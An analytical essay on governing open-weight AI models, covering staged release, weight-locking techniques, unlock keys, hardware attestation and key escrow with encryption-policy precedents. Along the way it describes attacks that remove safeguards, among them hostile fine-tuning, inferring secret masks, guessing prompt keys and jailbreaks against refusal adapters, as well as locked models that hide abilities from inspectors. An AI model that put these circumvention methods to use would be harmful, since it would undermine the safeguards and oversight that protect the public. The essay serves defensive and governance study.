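Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by its own framework and without external oversight. SecureBio's tests only partly answer this objection, because OpenAI still made the decision. But gpt-oss had no lock, so anyone who doubted the result could download the weights and try a different attack. If OpenAI had locked the weights, outsiders would have had to take far more of the result on trust.

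Thinking Machines followed a similar procedure with its Inkling models in 2026. It ran its own tests, including a fine-tuning study meant to elicit the most harmful behaviour the models were capable of, and gave four outside organisations early access. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company published the full model's weights at launch but held back those of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until after testing.

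Thinking Machines added a hosted stage for its next generation. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated 5 November, announced that the model was available for fine-tuning on Tinker while its weights remained closed. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished. A week is long enough to catch an obvious fault but short for a serious audit. Announcing the date in advance is also hard to reconcile with the company's principle that access should widen only when the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should halt a release.

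DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a more formal rule on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the company sorts its unreleased models into three tiers for each kind of risk:

- **L1** models are less capable than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish them after a standard safety assessment.
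- **L2** models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. They need further analysis, safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee.
- **L3** models match or exceed the best closed ones. The committee can approve them only if the assessment shows a sufficient safety margin.

Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that DeepSeek removes the filters that protect its online service when it tests models it plans to publish. This does not replace testing with hostile fine-tuning. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own departments, with outside experts invited only when necessary, so the company is still evaluating itself.

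If a tier is defined by comparison with other open models, its limit also rises whenever a rival publishes a more dangerous one, so the least cautious developer in effect sets the limit for L1. Wallace and colleagues warn that their own approach has this problem, because a series of releases could each add little risk but together reach a dangerous level. They recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its relative risk.

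### What to establish before publishing a locked model

Developers have few precedents to follow. None of the 16 technical reports that Casper and colleagues examined mentions tamper-resistant training or staged deployment. The evidence on locks suggests three requirements, each extending an existing proposal for ordinary open models.

Outside auditors should have access to an unlocked copy. Partnership on AI recommends that developers let independent researchers test a model before release, and Thinking Machines recommends letting vetted researchers study its internal workings. If the model is locked, both groups would need access to the unlocked version. But an auditor's copy can leak, as LLaMA did, and anyone who obtained it could modify the model without having to break the lock.

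Özcan and colleagues propose sandboxes, controlled environments in which researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. A sandbox on the developer's servers would reduce the risk of a leak, but the developer could also watch the audit and cut off an auditor who asked inconvenient questions. An independent institute could run the sandbox instead. Access should continue after publication, since people often think of the right test only after something has gone wrong.

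The developer should also publish the result of an attack test with a stated budget. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers measure attacks in different ways, including training steps, computing and effort, which makes the results hard to compare. An attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A useful report would give the money or GPU-hours spent, the data and expertise the attackers had, and the number of different settings they tried.

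A locked model needs two tests. The first measures what an attacker could do with the unlocked original. If that is acceptable, as OpenAI judged it to be for gpt-oss, the developer does not need a lock for safety. If it is not, the release decision depends on the second test, which measures the cost of removing the lock. Suppose, with invented figures, that the attacker in the first test has $1 million and that removing the lock costs $50,000. The attacker would still have $950,000 for retraining, so the lock would hardly change the result.

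Finally, the developer should record the hash of every file involved. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, not the exact file OpenAI published. They considered the two similar, and anyone could check by testing the published weights. Outsiders who download a locked model need to know that their file came from the model the auditors examined, and hashes alone cannot show this.

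The auditors could make that connection themselves. SpecDef takes seconds to apply, so they could lock their own copy with the developer's settings and check that its hash matches the published file's. DLR-Lock involves training, which may not produce the same weights twice, so the auditors would have to supervise the locking or run it on a machine they trusted.

### Who passes the vetting

Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only verified researchers download powerful models with clear scientific uses. dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, and the UK Biobank restrict medical records this way. This arrangement suits people whose employers can vouch for them and meet the security requirements, but it is harder on independent researchers, small companies and universities without much administrative support.

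Another weakness of the comparison with medical data is that a researcher can often answer a medical question without keeping a copy of the records, whereas many uses of an AI model depend on running or adapting it every day. Petropoulos and colleagues accept that restricted medical databases are only an analogy and that applying the principle to AI would require careful new design.

Richer countries would probably gain most from vetting, because they have more of the institutions that developers already know and trust. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any open tier, "leaving most of the world without access to them". They regard that outcome as a natural consequence of a robust safety policy, and possibly the safest course. But it would also exclude people in regions that seem to have benefited from open AI tools. The paper cites a GitHub report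 that found a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America in 2024 and linked it indirectly to the availability of such tools.

A lock could make vetting less exclusionary, since people who failed it could still download and run the locked version. However, they could not adapt the model, which may be what they need most. For example, a university in Malawi could use a locked model in English but might not be able to afford to train it in Chichewa.

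*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, run the access tiers and sort users by purpose, such as learning, exploration or frontier work. This would stop a developer from choosing only friendly auditors or shutting out competitors. It would not necessarily help users in poorer countries, who might then depend on a foreign regulator instead of a foreign company.

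### Competition from models without locks

An attacker who finds one model locked can use another. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests. A lock on gpt-oss would therefore have given little lasting protection, even if nobody had broken it.

Locks and staged release are more useful for a model that is well ahead of its open rivals. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that gap holds, restricting a leading model gives defenders at most about a year before an attacker can download something equivalent. That time could be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use it to repair software. It would help victims of sexual deepfakes less, because the tools for making deepfakes are already in circulation.

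Ordinary customers can also switch to an unlocked model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that China has embraced open-weight models and that researchers believe this is narrowing its gap with the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that companies choose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They called this use a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

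The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models. An American developer that locked its model would give up one of the advantages that attract companies to Chinese models. Partnership on AI similarly argues that restrictive licences may push users towards more open alternatives and so reduce investment in the safest models. A developer that wants to lock its model without losing customers needs a way to let approved users fine-tune it.

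## Keys that reopen a locked model, in the weights and in hardware

A developer could lock a published model and still let approved people fine-tune it by keeping a secret key that undoes the lock. SpecDef and DLR-Lock have no such key, so a developer who uses either can let someone fine-tune the model only by giving them an unlocked copy, which they could pass on to anyone.

A "governance key" here means a secret that an accountable party holds and can use to reopen a locked model for inspection, repair or authorised fine-tuning. The term has no settled technical meaning. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) uses a similar term, "capability keys", for information that draws out a model's dangerous abilities or gets past its safeguards. A prompt that defeats a model's refusals would be one example.

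*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contains the closest proposal to a governance key. Under its version of "model locking", AI chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and nobody could run the model outside approved machines until an oversight body granted the decryption key. The purpose is to control release, though the body could also use its key to give inspectors access.

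### Use, fine-tuning and inspection

A key can let somebody use a model, fine-tune it or inspect it. A hospital that wants summaries of its records only needs to use the model. If the model handles medical shorthand badly, the hospital also needs to fine-tune it and keep the result. An inspector may need to use and fine-tune the model for a few days, but can then leave with the test results and no copy of the model.

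Keys in the weights rarely separate these powers, because anyone who has a complete set of working weights can do all three. Hardware can separate them by keeping the weights inside a protected program that carries out only certain operations.

### A secret list of trained weights

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* describes private-mask pre-training, a lock that the developer builds in from the start:

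1. The developer trains a new model briefly and measures the size of the gradient for every weight.
2. The developer marks the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. Once this selection has almost stopped changing, it becomes the mask.
3. The developer trains the model in full, but updates only the marked weights. The other 30% keep their random starting values, although they still take part in every calculation.
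4. The developer publishes all the weights and keeps the mask secret.

Ordinary fine-tuning of the published model also changes the unmarked weights, which hold random values. Training had adjusted the marked weights to fit those values, so changing the random values disturbs what the model has learned.

The researchers tested this on two language-model designs, GPT-2 and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. They trained each from scratch with and without a mask, then fine-tuned all the weights without the mask. The table shows accuracy on three tasks after fine-tuning.

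| Task | Guessing | GPT-2, no mask | GPT-2, masked | TinyLlama, no mask | TinyLlama, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 50% | 79.2% | 65.9% | 83.1% | 76.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? (MNLI) | 33% | 36.4% | 33.3% | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 50% | 51.2% | 50.5% | 79.4% | 63.8% |

Unauthorised fine-tuning still worked on TinyLlama, but less well. On MNLI, the masked model gained about 27 percentage points from fine-tuning, compared with 34 for the ordinary one. An attacker using LoRA did slightly better, reaching 61.2%. The GPT-2 results on MNLI and QNLI are uninformative because neither version learned much.

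When the researchers used the mask to fine-tune just the marked weights, TinyLlama did as well as or better than it did under unauthorised fine-tuning, but they say this only partly mitigates the damage. A paying customer would therefore get a less adaptable model than if the developer had never used the lock. An inspector would be worse off than with DLR-Lock, because the model has been locked since its training began and the developer has no unlocked original to lend.

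There is only weak evidence that the mask leaves a model's ordinary abilities intact. The researchers trained on about 164 million tokens, or roughly one token for every seven weights in TinyLlama. Before fine-tuning, both versions of TinyLlama scored close to chance on MNLI, so they had little skill at that task for the mask to damage.

The mathematical argument for the method also has a gap. According to the argument, changing the unmarked weights does harm that grows with the square of the learning rate. But the calculation also contains a term proportional to the learning rate itself, which could help or hurt the model. This term is larger than the squared one at the small learning rates on which the argument depends.

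An attacker might also be able to work out the mask. The researchers argue that the gradients of marked and unmarked weights overlap too much to tell apart, at least from only a few measurements. But their comparison leaves out gradients close to zero, which an attacker could use as a clue because most of them belong to unmarked weights. The random starting values also have to stay secret. The unmarked weights still have those values, so anyone who could regenerate them would find the mask by checking which weights had never changed.

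### Withholding a few weights

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a method for locking a finished model. AdaLoc ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their weights and sets the weights of the top 5% to zero in the distributed file. The original values of those weights are the key, and writing them back restores the model.

Earlier schemes of this type tended to fail when the owner updated the model. In one test, the researchers adapted a locked image classifier to recognise 100 kinds of object. Under three older schemes, the updated model was 76% to 87% accurate even without the key. AdaLoc avoids this by fine-tuning only the withheld values, so the rest of the file never changes. Its updated model was 89% accurate with the key and 1% accurate without it, which is no better than guessing. The owner can also send customers a new key instead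 of a new model.

Attackers who fine-tuned the locked file on a fifth of the training data recovered little. They reached 6% on the same task, and 27% and 28% on two easier ones where guessing scores 10%. Wang and colleagues have not tested AdaLoc on models that generate text. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a key made up of 5% of the weights would contain 350 million values, or about 700 megabytes at two bytes each. The researchers propose keeping the key in a protected part of the processor, but that part usually has only about 10 megabytes of memory available.

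AdaLoc's way of handling updates would make inspection harder. If a licensed customer fine-tuned the model for harm, the harmful changes would all be in the customer's new key. The developer's key would open only the original model, so an inspector would need the customer's key to examine the fine-tuned version.

### A prompt as the key

*ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) locks image-recognition models with a written instruction, such as "with oil pastel". The developer uses an image-editing model to apply the instruction to 95% of the training pictures and keeps their correct labels, then leaves the other 5% unedited but labels them wrongly. A model trained on this mixture recognises only pictures edited in the same way. To unlock it, a user needs the instruction, the editing model and its settings.

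On everyday pictures, the locked models averaged about 6% accuracy without the key and 92% with it, compared with 94% for models that had no lock. The lock was weaker on chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, one locked model still scored 0.70 without the key, down from 0.84. An unauthorised user could therefore get some value from it.

A short instruction is also easy to guess. Gao and colleagues tried a range of plausible instructions on a model that recognises pet breeds, and its accuracy averaged 63%. They then assumed that ten edited pictures had leaked and used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to suggest the instruction, which raised the average to 68%. Adding a LoRA file to the editing model, without revealing which one, reduced these averages to 6% and 37%. The choice of file therefore protects the model better than the instruction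 does.

A model locked this way looks incompetent to an inspector without the key. Fine-tuning may recover the hidden ability, as it often did with the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues. An inspector could therefore use fine-tuning to uncover the ability, but the lock may not stop an attacker with suitable training data from doing the same.

### Feature locks without a password

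*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) avoids passwords, which customers can share and attackers can guess or extract from the weights. It lets a company charge separately for abilities such as mathematics or writing database queries. For each ability, the company trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse requests that need that ability. When a customer logs in, the company's server attaches the adapters for every ability the customer has not paid for.

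This approach needs only one adapter per ability. With ten abilities, the company trains ten adapters instead of 1,023 separate models, one for every combination. However, simply adding several adapters together made the model refuse everything, repeating "Sorry, sorry". The researchers fixed this by limiting the combined adapter in each layer to the strength of the strongest single one. If adapters with strengths of 3 and 4 add up to 7, the server multiplies the result by 4/7.

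In their tests, the model refused every ordinary request for a locked ability, and prompts designed to get around the refusals worked less than 5% of the time. Performance on the unlocked abilities fell by less than 7%.

Locket works only while the model stays on the company's server, because anyone who had the weights could leave the adapters off. But it would suit a hosted inspection. The company could give an inspector's account the model without the adapters, then close the account afterward. The inspector would still have to trust that this was the model the company's customers were using.

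### Weights that only protected hardware can read

With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, a developer can let customers run a model on their own premises without giving them readable weights:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and writes a program to run them.
2. The customer starts the program inside the TEE.
3. The processor computes the program's hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed statement is called an attestation.
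4. The developer's server checks the signature and the hash, then sends the decryption key to the protected program.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and runs the model.

The program determines what the customer can do. One program might only answer prompts, while another might let an inspector fine-tune the model and see the test scores, then erase the altered weights. These limits hold only if the manufacturer built the chip correctly and attackers cannot infer secrets from signs such as the chip's timing or power use.

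Speed has been a serious limitation. *DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a TEE without access to a GPU runs language models about 50 times more slowly. Some newer Nvidia GPUs, including the H100, have their own protected mode, but few ordinary devices contain them.

DistilLock gets around this by running scrambled weights on an ordinary GPU and keeping the secret order in the TEE. Suppose a model multiplies the input (3, 4) by the weights (2, 5), giving 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26. The developer publishes the weights in the order (5, 2). If the TEE swaps the input to (4, 3), the GPU calculates 4 × 5 + 3 × 2 and still gets 26. Without the swap, it gets the wrong answer, 3 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 23.

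In the two models for which the researchers reported the TEE's workload, it did about 1% of the arithmetic or less. In simulated attacks, training a copy from the scrambled weights worked no better on average than training one from random numbers. Mohanty and colleagues calculate that guessing the order would be infeasible, though this does not rule out a cleverer way of working it out.

### Linking a running model to an audited file

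A TEE can also hide a harmful model. In the five steps above, the attestation covers the program but not the weights, so it would still be valid whatever weights the program loaded, and neither a customer nor an inspector could tell which they were. The maker of a harmful model could sell access to it on this hardware while preventing everyone else from reading, editing or fine-tuning it.

Adding the hash of the weights to the attestation would solve this problem:

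1. An auditor examines the unlocked weights and publishes their hash with the findings.
2. The protected program decrypts the weights and computes their hash before running them.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the program's hash, the weights' hash and a random number that the user has just sent. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.
4. The user checks the signature and compares both hashes with the published ones.

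The program has to compute the hash after decryption, because the same file encrypted with a different key would have a different hash. Its source code should be public so that outsiders can confirm it performs these steps. The statement should also cover anything else that affects the model's answers, including adapters, filters and standing instructions. Otherwise a company could attach a Locket adapter to the audited model and change its behaviour without changing the hash of the base weights.

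Ansari (2026) expects in *Beyond Training* that attestation tying an answer to a specific model will be feasible within about two to three years. Google already sells protected machines and an attestation service, but in May 2026 it did not offer this protection through the interface to its hosted models. Anthropic and OpenAI documented nothing comparable.

Ansari also assessed the method against 12 combinations of an adversary's role and capability. It was adequate against two, partly effective against six and inadequate against one, while the other three were not applicable. Even a perfect attestation would show only that the running model is the one the auditor examined, so it would not reveal a hidden behaviour that the auditor had missed.

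### Permission for every answer

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model that anyone can download but that works properly only with the owner's permission for each prompt. The name stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". The user sends the owner a code computed from the prompt, such as its hash. The owner signs the code with a secret key and returns the result as a permission token. The model checks that the token matches the prompt. The owner can refuse any request and count every use, without necessarily reading the prompts.

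Ordinary software cannot enforce this, because a user with the complete program can find the line that checks the token and delete it. The researchers considered three stronger options. The owner could scatter the check throughout the model's calculations, which makes it harder to remove but offers no guarantee; put the check and the model inside a TEE; or use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data but often makes them 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. The researchers judged this encryption infeasible for full-sized language models. They also ruled out TEEs for models with billions of parameters, because they considered suitable GPUs not yet commercially available. The protected mode of GPUs such as the H100 may ease the problem with TEEs.

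Even a perfect check would not prevent copying, because every authorised answer can serve as a training example for an imitation. Cheng and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of answers an imitator needs grows in proportion to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here d measures the model's complexity, ε is the average squared error the imitator will accept, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many answers. An owner who wants to prevent copying has to cap the number of answers, but a low cap would also restrict inspectors who question the model.

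OML 1.0, the version the researchers built, is designed to detect unreported use of a model but does not block any use. The owner trains secret questions and answers, called fingerprints, into the model. Companies that host it put down a deposit and agree to report every use. Testers ask these companies the secret questions, and a correct answer with no matching report is evidence of unreported use. If a company hides 10% of its use, the chance that 50 questions all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The method cannot catch somebody who runs the model privately, and it gives inspectors no new access to the weights.

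### Revoking, replacing and leaking keys

The table shows what each key allows and what happens when something goes wrong with it. OML 1.0 is not included because its fingerprints do not unlock anything.

| Design | What the key allows | Can the issuer revoke it? | Can the issuer replace it after release? | What one leak costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private mask | Better fine-tuning | No | No, except by training a new model | Anyone can fine-tune every copy as well as an approved user |
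| Withheld weights (AdaLoc) | Use, fine-tuning and inspection | No | For later versions only | The version that the key opens is available to everyone |
| ModelLock | Use | No | Only by retraining and publishing again | Anyone with the full key can use every copy |
| Locket | Use of particular abilities | Yes | Yes, by changing the customer's login | One customer's access, until the company closes the account |
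| Encrypted or scrambled weights in a TEE | Whatever the protected program permits | Only if the program has to keep asking for permission | For new copies only | The whole model, if the secret that decrypts or unscrambles it gets out |
| OML permission token | One answer | The owner can refuse further tokens | Each prompt needs a new token anyway | One answer for a token, but unlimited use if the owner's signing key leaks |

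Nobody can revoke a key to published weights, because anyone who has both the weights and the key can use the model without further permission. Such keys are also easy to share. A mask for TinyLlama, at one bit per weight, takes up about 140 megabytes, and a ModelLock instruction can fit in a text message. Wang and colleagues suggest issuing a new key with each update so that a leaked key cannot open later versions, but they leave revocation for future work.

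A TEE lets the developer revoke access to a model, but it makes the customer dependent on the developer's continued permission. If the protected program has to request permission every day, the developer can cut off a dishonest customer within a day, but a hospital that loses its internet connection would also lose its model. A monthly check would reduce that risk but give the dishonest customer up to a month of further use. Neither arrangement helps once somebody has extracted the decrypted weights.

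### What auditors would need

Most of these keys are meant to help owners sell access or prevent copying. A key for auditors should restore the original model completely. AdaLoc's key does this, but a private mask does not, so a failed test with the mask would be as inconclusive as one on a locked model.

An independent party should also check the key before the model's release. They could use it to open the file that the developer intends to publish, then compare the hash of the result with the hash of the weights that auditors examined. Otherwise inspectors might not discover that a key doesn't work until they urgently need it.

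A hardware key could give inspectors access to a model without giving them a copy, as a trial by the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic showed. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the non-profit OpenMined put an Anthropic model and the institute's secret biology questions inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which hid the questions from Anthropic and the weights from the institute. After setup, the test took under two hours.

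The trial covered only questions and answers. The same arrangement could support gradients or fine-tuning if the protected program allowed them. But each side could veto any calculation, so the arrangement works only when the developer cooperates. A key meant for accountability would have to permit some tests that the developer could not refuse.

Finally, the key has to work on variants, but a key that opens the original model may not open a version that a customer has changed, as with AdaLoc. Developers could require customers authorised to fine-tune a model to deposit a working key and a hash for each variant they release. Someone who had stolen a key would ignore that requirement, and inspectors would have to break the lock on the resulting variant themselves.

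## Who should hold the keys, and what encryption escrow shows

Key escrow means depositing a copy of a secret key with a third party, who may release it only under agreed conditions. For a locked model, escrow could give inspectors access when the developer refuses, goes out of business or loses its key. Governments have pursued a similar arrangement for encrypted messages since 1993, with little success. Some of the reasons they failed do not apply to AI models, but the makers of harmful models have no more reason to deposit a key than criminals who encrypt their messages.

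### The developer, a regulator or an auditor

Leaving the key with the developer adds the least risk of theft, because the developer normally keeps the original, unlocked model anyway. But the developer could also refuse an inspection, and would be most tempted to when it had something to hide.

A regulator with the keys could unlock the model over the developer's objections, and a court could review that decision. But the regulator's government might want the unlocked model for its own purposes, such as developing weapons. Holding the keys to many models would also make the regulator an attractive target for foreign spies.

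An independent auditor would know how to use the key and have less reason to misuse the model. But an auditor that depends on developers for its income may hesitate to offend them, and a small organisation may be unable to keep out state hackers.

### Splitting a key between custodians

Custodians can share the key so that none of them can use it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

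Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates a share for each custodian:

share = 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

The arithmetic works because 11 is prime. Each result is the remainder after dividing by 11, so it falls between 0 and 10. The developer takes x = 1 and gets 10. The regulator takes x = 2 and gets 13, which leaves a remainder of 2. The auditor takes x = 3 and gets 16, which leaves 5.

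If the regulator and the auditor combine their shares, they can see that the line rises from 2 to 5 in one step, so its slope is 3. Going back two steps from the regulator's share gives 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, and adding 11 gives the key, 7.

The auditor alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the 11 possible keys fits the auditor's share of 5 with exactly one slope, and all remain equally likely. For example, the share could also have come from a key of 2 with a slope of 1, or a key of 8 with a slope of 10. A real scheme works the same way but uses a prime nearly 80 digits long. If the key is a large file, as with AdaLoc's withheld weights, the developer can encrypt the file and split the short key that decrypts it.

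Splitting the key so that any two custodians can rebuild it protects against one thief, one dishonest custodian or one lost share. It does not help if two custodians conspire, or if one government can give orders to both. When two custodians combine their shares, whoever controls the computer they use could copy the complete key. Combining the shares inside a trusted execution environment could reduce this risk. Splitting a key does not show that it works, so it still needs testing before release.

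Sharing also cannot protect the developer's own unlocked copy. The table uses invented figures to show how much risk each arrangement adds. It assumes that a thief has a 5% chance each year of breaking into any one organisation, that any outside custodian has a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to help when inspectors need it, and that all these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that someone steals the unlocked model or a working key | Chance that inspectors get in without the developer |
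|---|---|---|
| Only the developer has the key | 5.0% | 0% |
| The regulator also has a complete key | 9.8% | 95% |
| Developer, regulator and auditor have one share each, and any two are enough | 5.2% | 90% |
| Regulator, auditor and a foreign institute have one share each, and any two are enough | 5.7% | 99% |

Giving the regulator a complete key almost doubles the risk of theft, while splitting the key adds little risk. The developer already has the original, so the third share is more useful if another outsider holds it. Choosing a custodian in another country also makes it harder for one government to obtain two shares. The benefit of splitting the key would be smaller in practice because the risks are not independent, since all the custodians might use the same flawed software.

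### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen to them. The National Security Agency had designed the cipher and kept it secret. Manufacturers did not have to use the chip, but the government hoped to make it a standard by buying phones that did.

Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to hold one part, and a unit of the Treasury was to hold the other. Police needed both parts, so losing either would have made the key useless. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, the same branch that wanted to listen in.

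For each call, the two phones agreed on a new 80-bit key. The sending chip attached a 128-bit label, called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained:

- the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key (80 bits);
- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- a checksum, a short code that the receiving chip used to check that the label was genuine (16 bits).

The chip encrypted the whole label with another key that all Clipper chips shared. Police would use that shared key to read the chip's serial number, then obtain the two parts of the chip's own key and use them to recover the key for the call. To stop callers from removing the label, the receiving chip refused to decrypt a call without a valid one.

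Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this check. As he explained in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), the checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random label would pass about once in 65,536 tries. His prototype took 38 milliseconds per try, so finding a label that worked took about 42 minutes on average. This was too slow for an ordinary phone call but practical for email. The sender could then use the government's strong encryption with a label that contained no usable key for the police.

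Blaze defeated the part of the design that made users comply, without breaking the cipher. A model developer could do something similar by depositing a key that does not open the model it publishes.

A longer checksum would have made Blaze's attack much harder, but it would not have created a market for the chip. Buyers gained nothing from a phone that the government could tap, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one. Free software such as PGP already offered strong encryption without escrow. Few people outside government bought Clipper phones, and the programme had effectively ended by 1996.

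### The expert reports of 1997 and 2015

The administration next proposed letting private companies hold the keys. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 11 cryptographers and computer scientists in all, examined this idea in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They asked what it would take to give police access, leaving aside whether police should have it. Governments wanted the keys to almost all encrypted data, day or night, within two hours of asking and without the user's knowledge. Thousands of custodians around the world would have to protect the keys of tens of millions of users and check urgent requests from police forces they did not know.

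The group also pointed out that businesses have their own reasons to keep spare keys for stored files, since an employee may lose a key or leave. They have little reason to keep spare keys for calls and messages, because they can repeat any that fail. Escrow for communications therefore served almost no one except the police.

Most of the group returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after American and British officials had again called for access. They raised three technical objections:

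- Modern messaging systems delete each key soon after use, so that someone who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Exceptional access would require somebody to keep those keys or a way to recreate them.
- Access for police makes a system more complicated, and complicated systems have more security flaws.
- The stored keys would attract skilled attackers, and one successful theft could expose a huge number of people.

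They also asked which governments would get access. A company that gives keys to the police in one country will find it hard to refuse the next country that asks, even one with a repressive government.

Good evidence supports the third objection. In 2004 and 2005 somebody took over the lawful wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network and listened in on about 100 people, including the prime minister. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied some information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. In both cases intruders exploited access that companies had built for the police, though neither case involved escrowed keys.

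### Britain's demand on Apple

Apple normally keeps the keys to its customers' iCloud data in its own data centres, so it can hand over data in response to a warrant. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys to most of their data on their own devices, and Apple then cannot read that data even if a court orders it to.

In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, describes such notices as secret orders that compel a company to change its services so that the state can use its surveillance powers. The notice remains secret, but according to court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, it required Apple to provide access under a warrant to data protected by the feature, and to remove the encryption where this was "reasonably practicable".

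Apple responded in February 2025 by withdrawing the feature from Britain. New British customers could no longer turn it on, and Apple told existing users that they would eventually have to turn it off. As of November 2026, Apple had not set them a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The same account, citing a timeline by the campaign group Privacy International, says Britain reportedly withdrew the first notice after the dispute began and later issued a second, believed to cover only British users. Apple challenged the narrower demand too, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*.

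For almost two years the government would not confirm that any notice existed. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice in its 19 November judgment, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The judges found that confirming this would give adversaries no information they could not already get elsewhere. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

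The government has a serious case for access. A spokesperson quoted by Martin pointed out that a judge can already authorise a search of a suspect's home, car or parcels, and argued that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, not technology companies. The spokesperson also said that Apple had lawfully helped investigators for years and that the notice only required it to remain able to do so. But for customers who use Advanced Data Protection, Apple could help investigators only by changing the design that prevents it from holding the keys.

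An AI developer that holds a model's key could receive a secret order to use it, and one without a key could be ordered to create one. An escrow agreement should therefore require the custodians to publish a record of every use of the key, after a delay if necessary. It should also specify which country's courts can order the key's release. A contract cannot override a secret order, but a second custodian abroad could refuse to contribute its share of the key.

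### The European Union's search for lawful access

The European Union has so far tried to find a safe method of access before requiring companies to provide one. In November 2024, a working group of officials and experts recommended that police should be able to obtain readable data in specific investigations, but that providers should not have to generally weaken end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient have the keys.

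The June 2025 terms of reference for the European Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* gave a new group of up to 15 members a year to look for technology that could give access to encrypted data. Three seats went to the EU's cybersecurity agency, its police agency and its data protection supervisor. The group had to list technical options, assess them and recommend how to develop those that passed. A suitable option would have to give access only to chosen people's data without weakening everyone else's security, and take account of attacks by foreign states.

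CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, quoted a colleague's summary of the project as "a roadmap for the development of a square that is also round". The description fits any plan that promises police access to every encrypted service with no loss of security. It is a little harsh on this project, because the group's task also included tools for examining seized devices, which do not require a spare key to everyone's messages.

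The Swedish Delegation's *Non-paper on Lawful Access to Data for Law Enforcement* (2026), written in April and circulated to other governments in June, calls for "lawful access by design". EU law would require messaging services to hand over readable content when a judge authorised it, and companies that refused would face penalties. Sweden argues that messaging apps and similar internet services now carry 97% of electronic messages, leaving investigators "increasingly blind". It also insists that the law must not weaken encryption. The paper does not explain how to achieve both. It refers to continuing work by standards bodies and to a Commission roadmap that had not yet been published.

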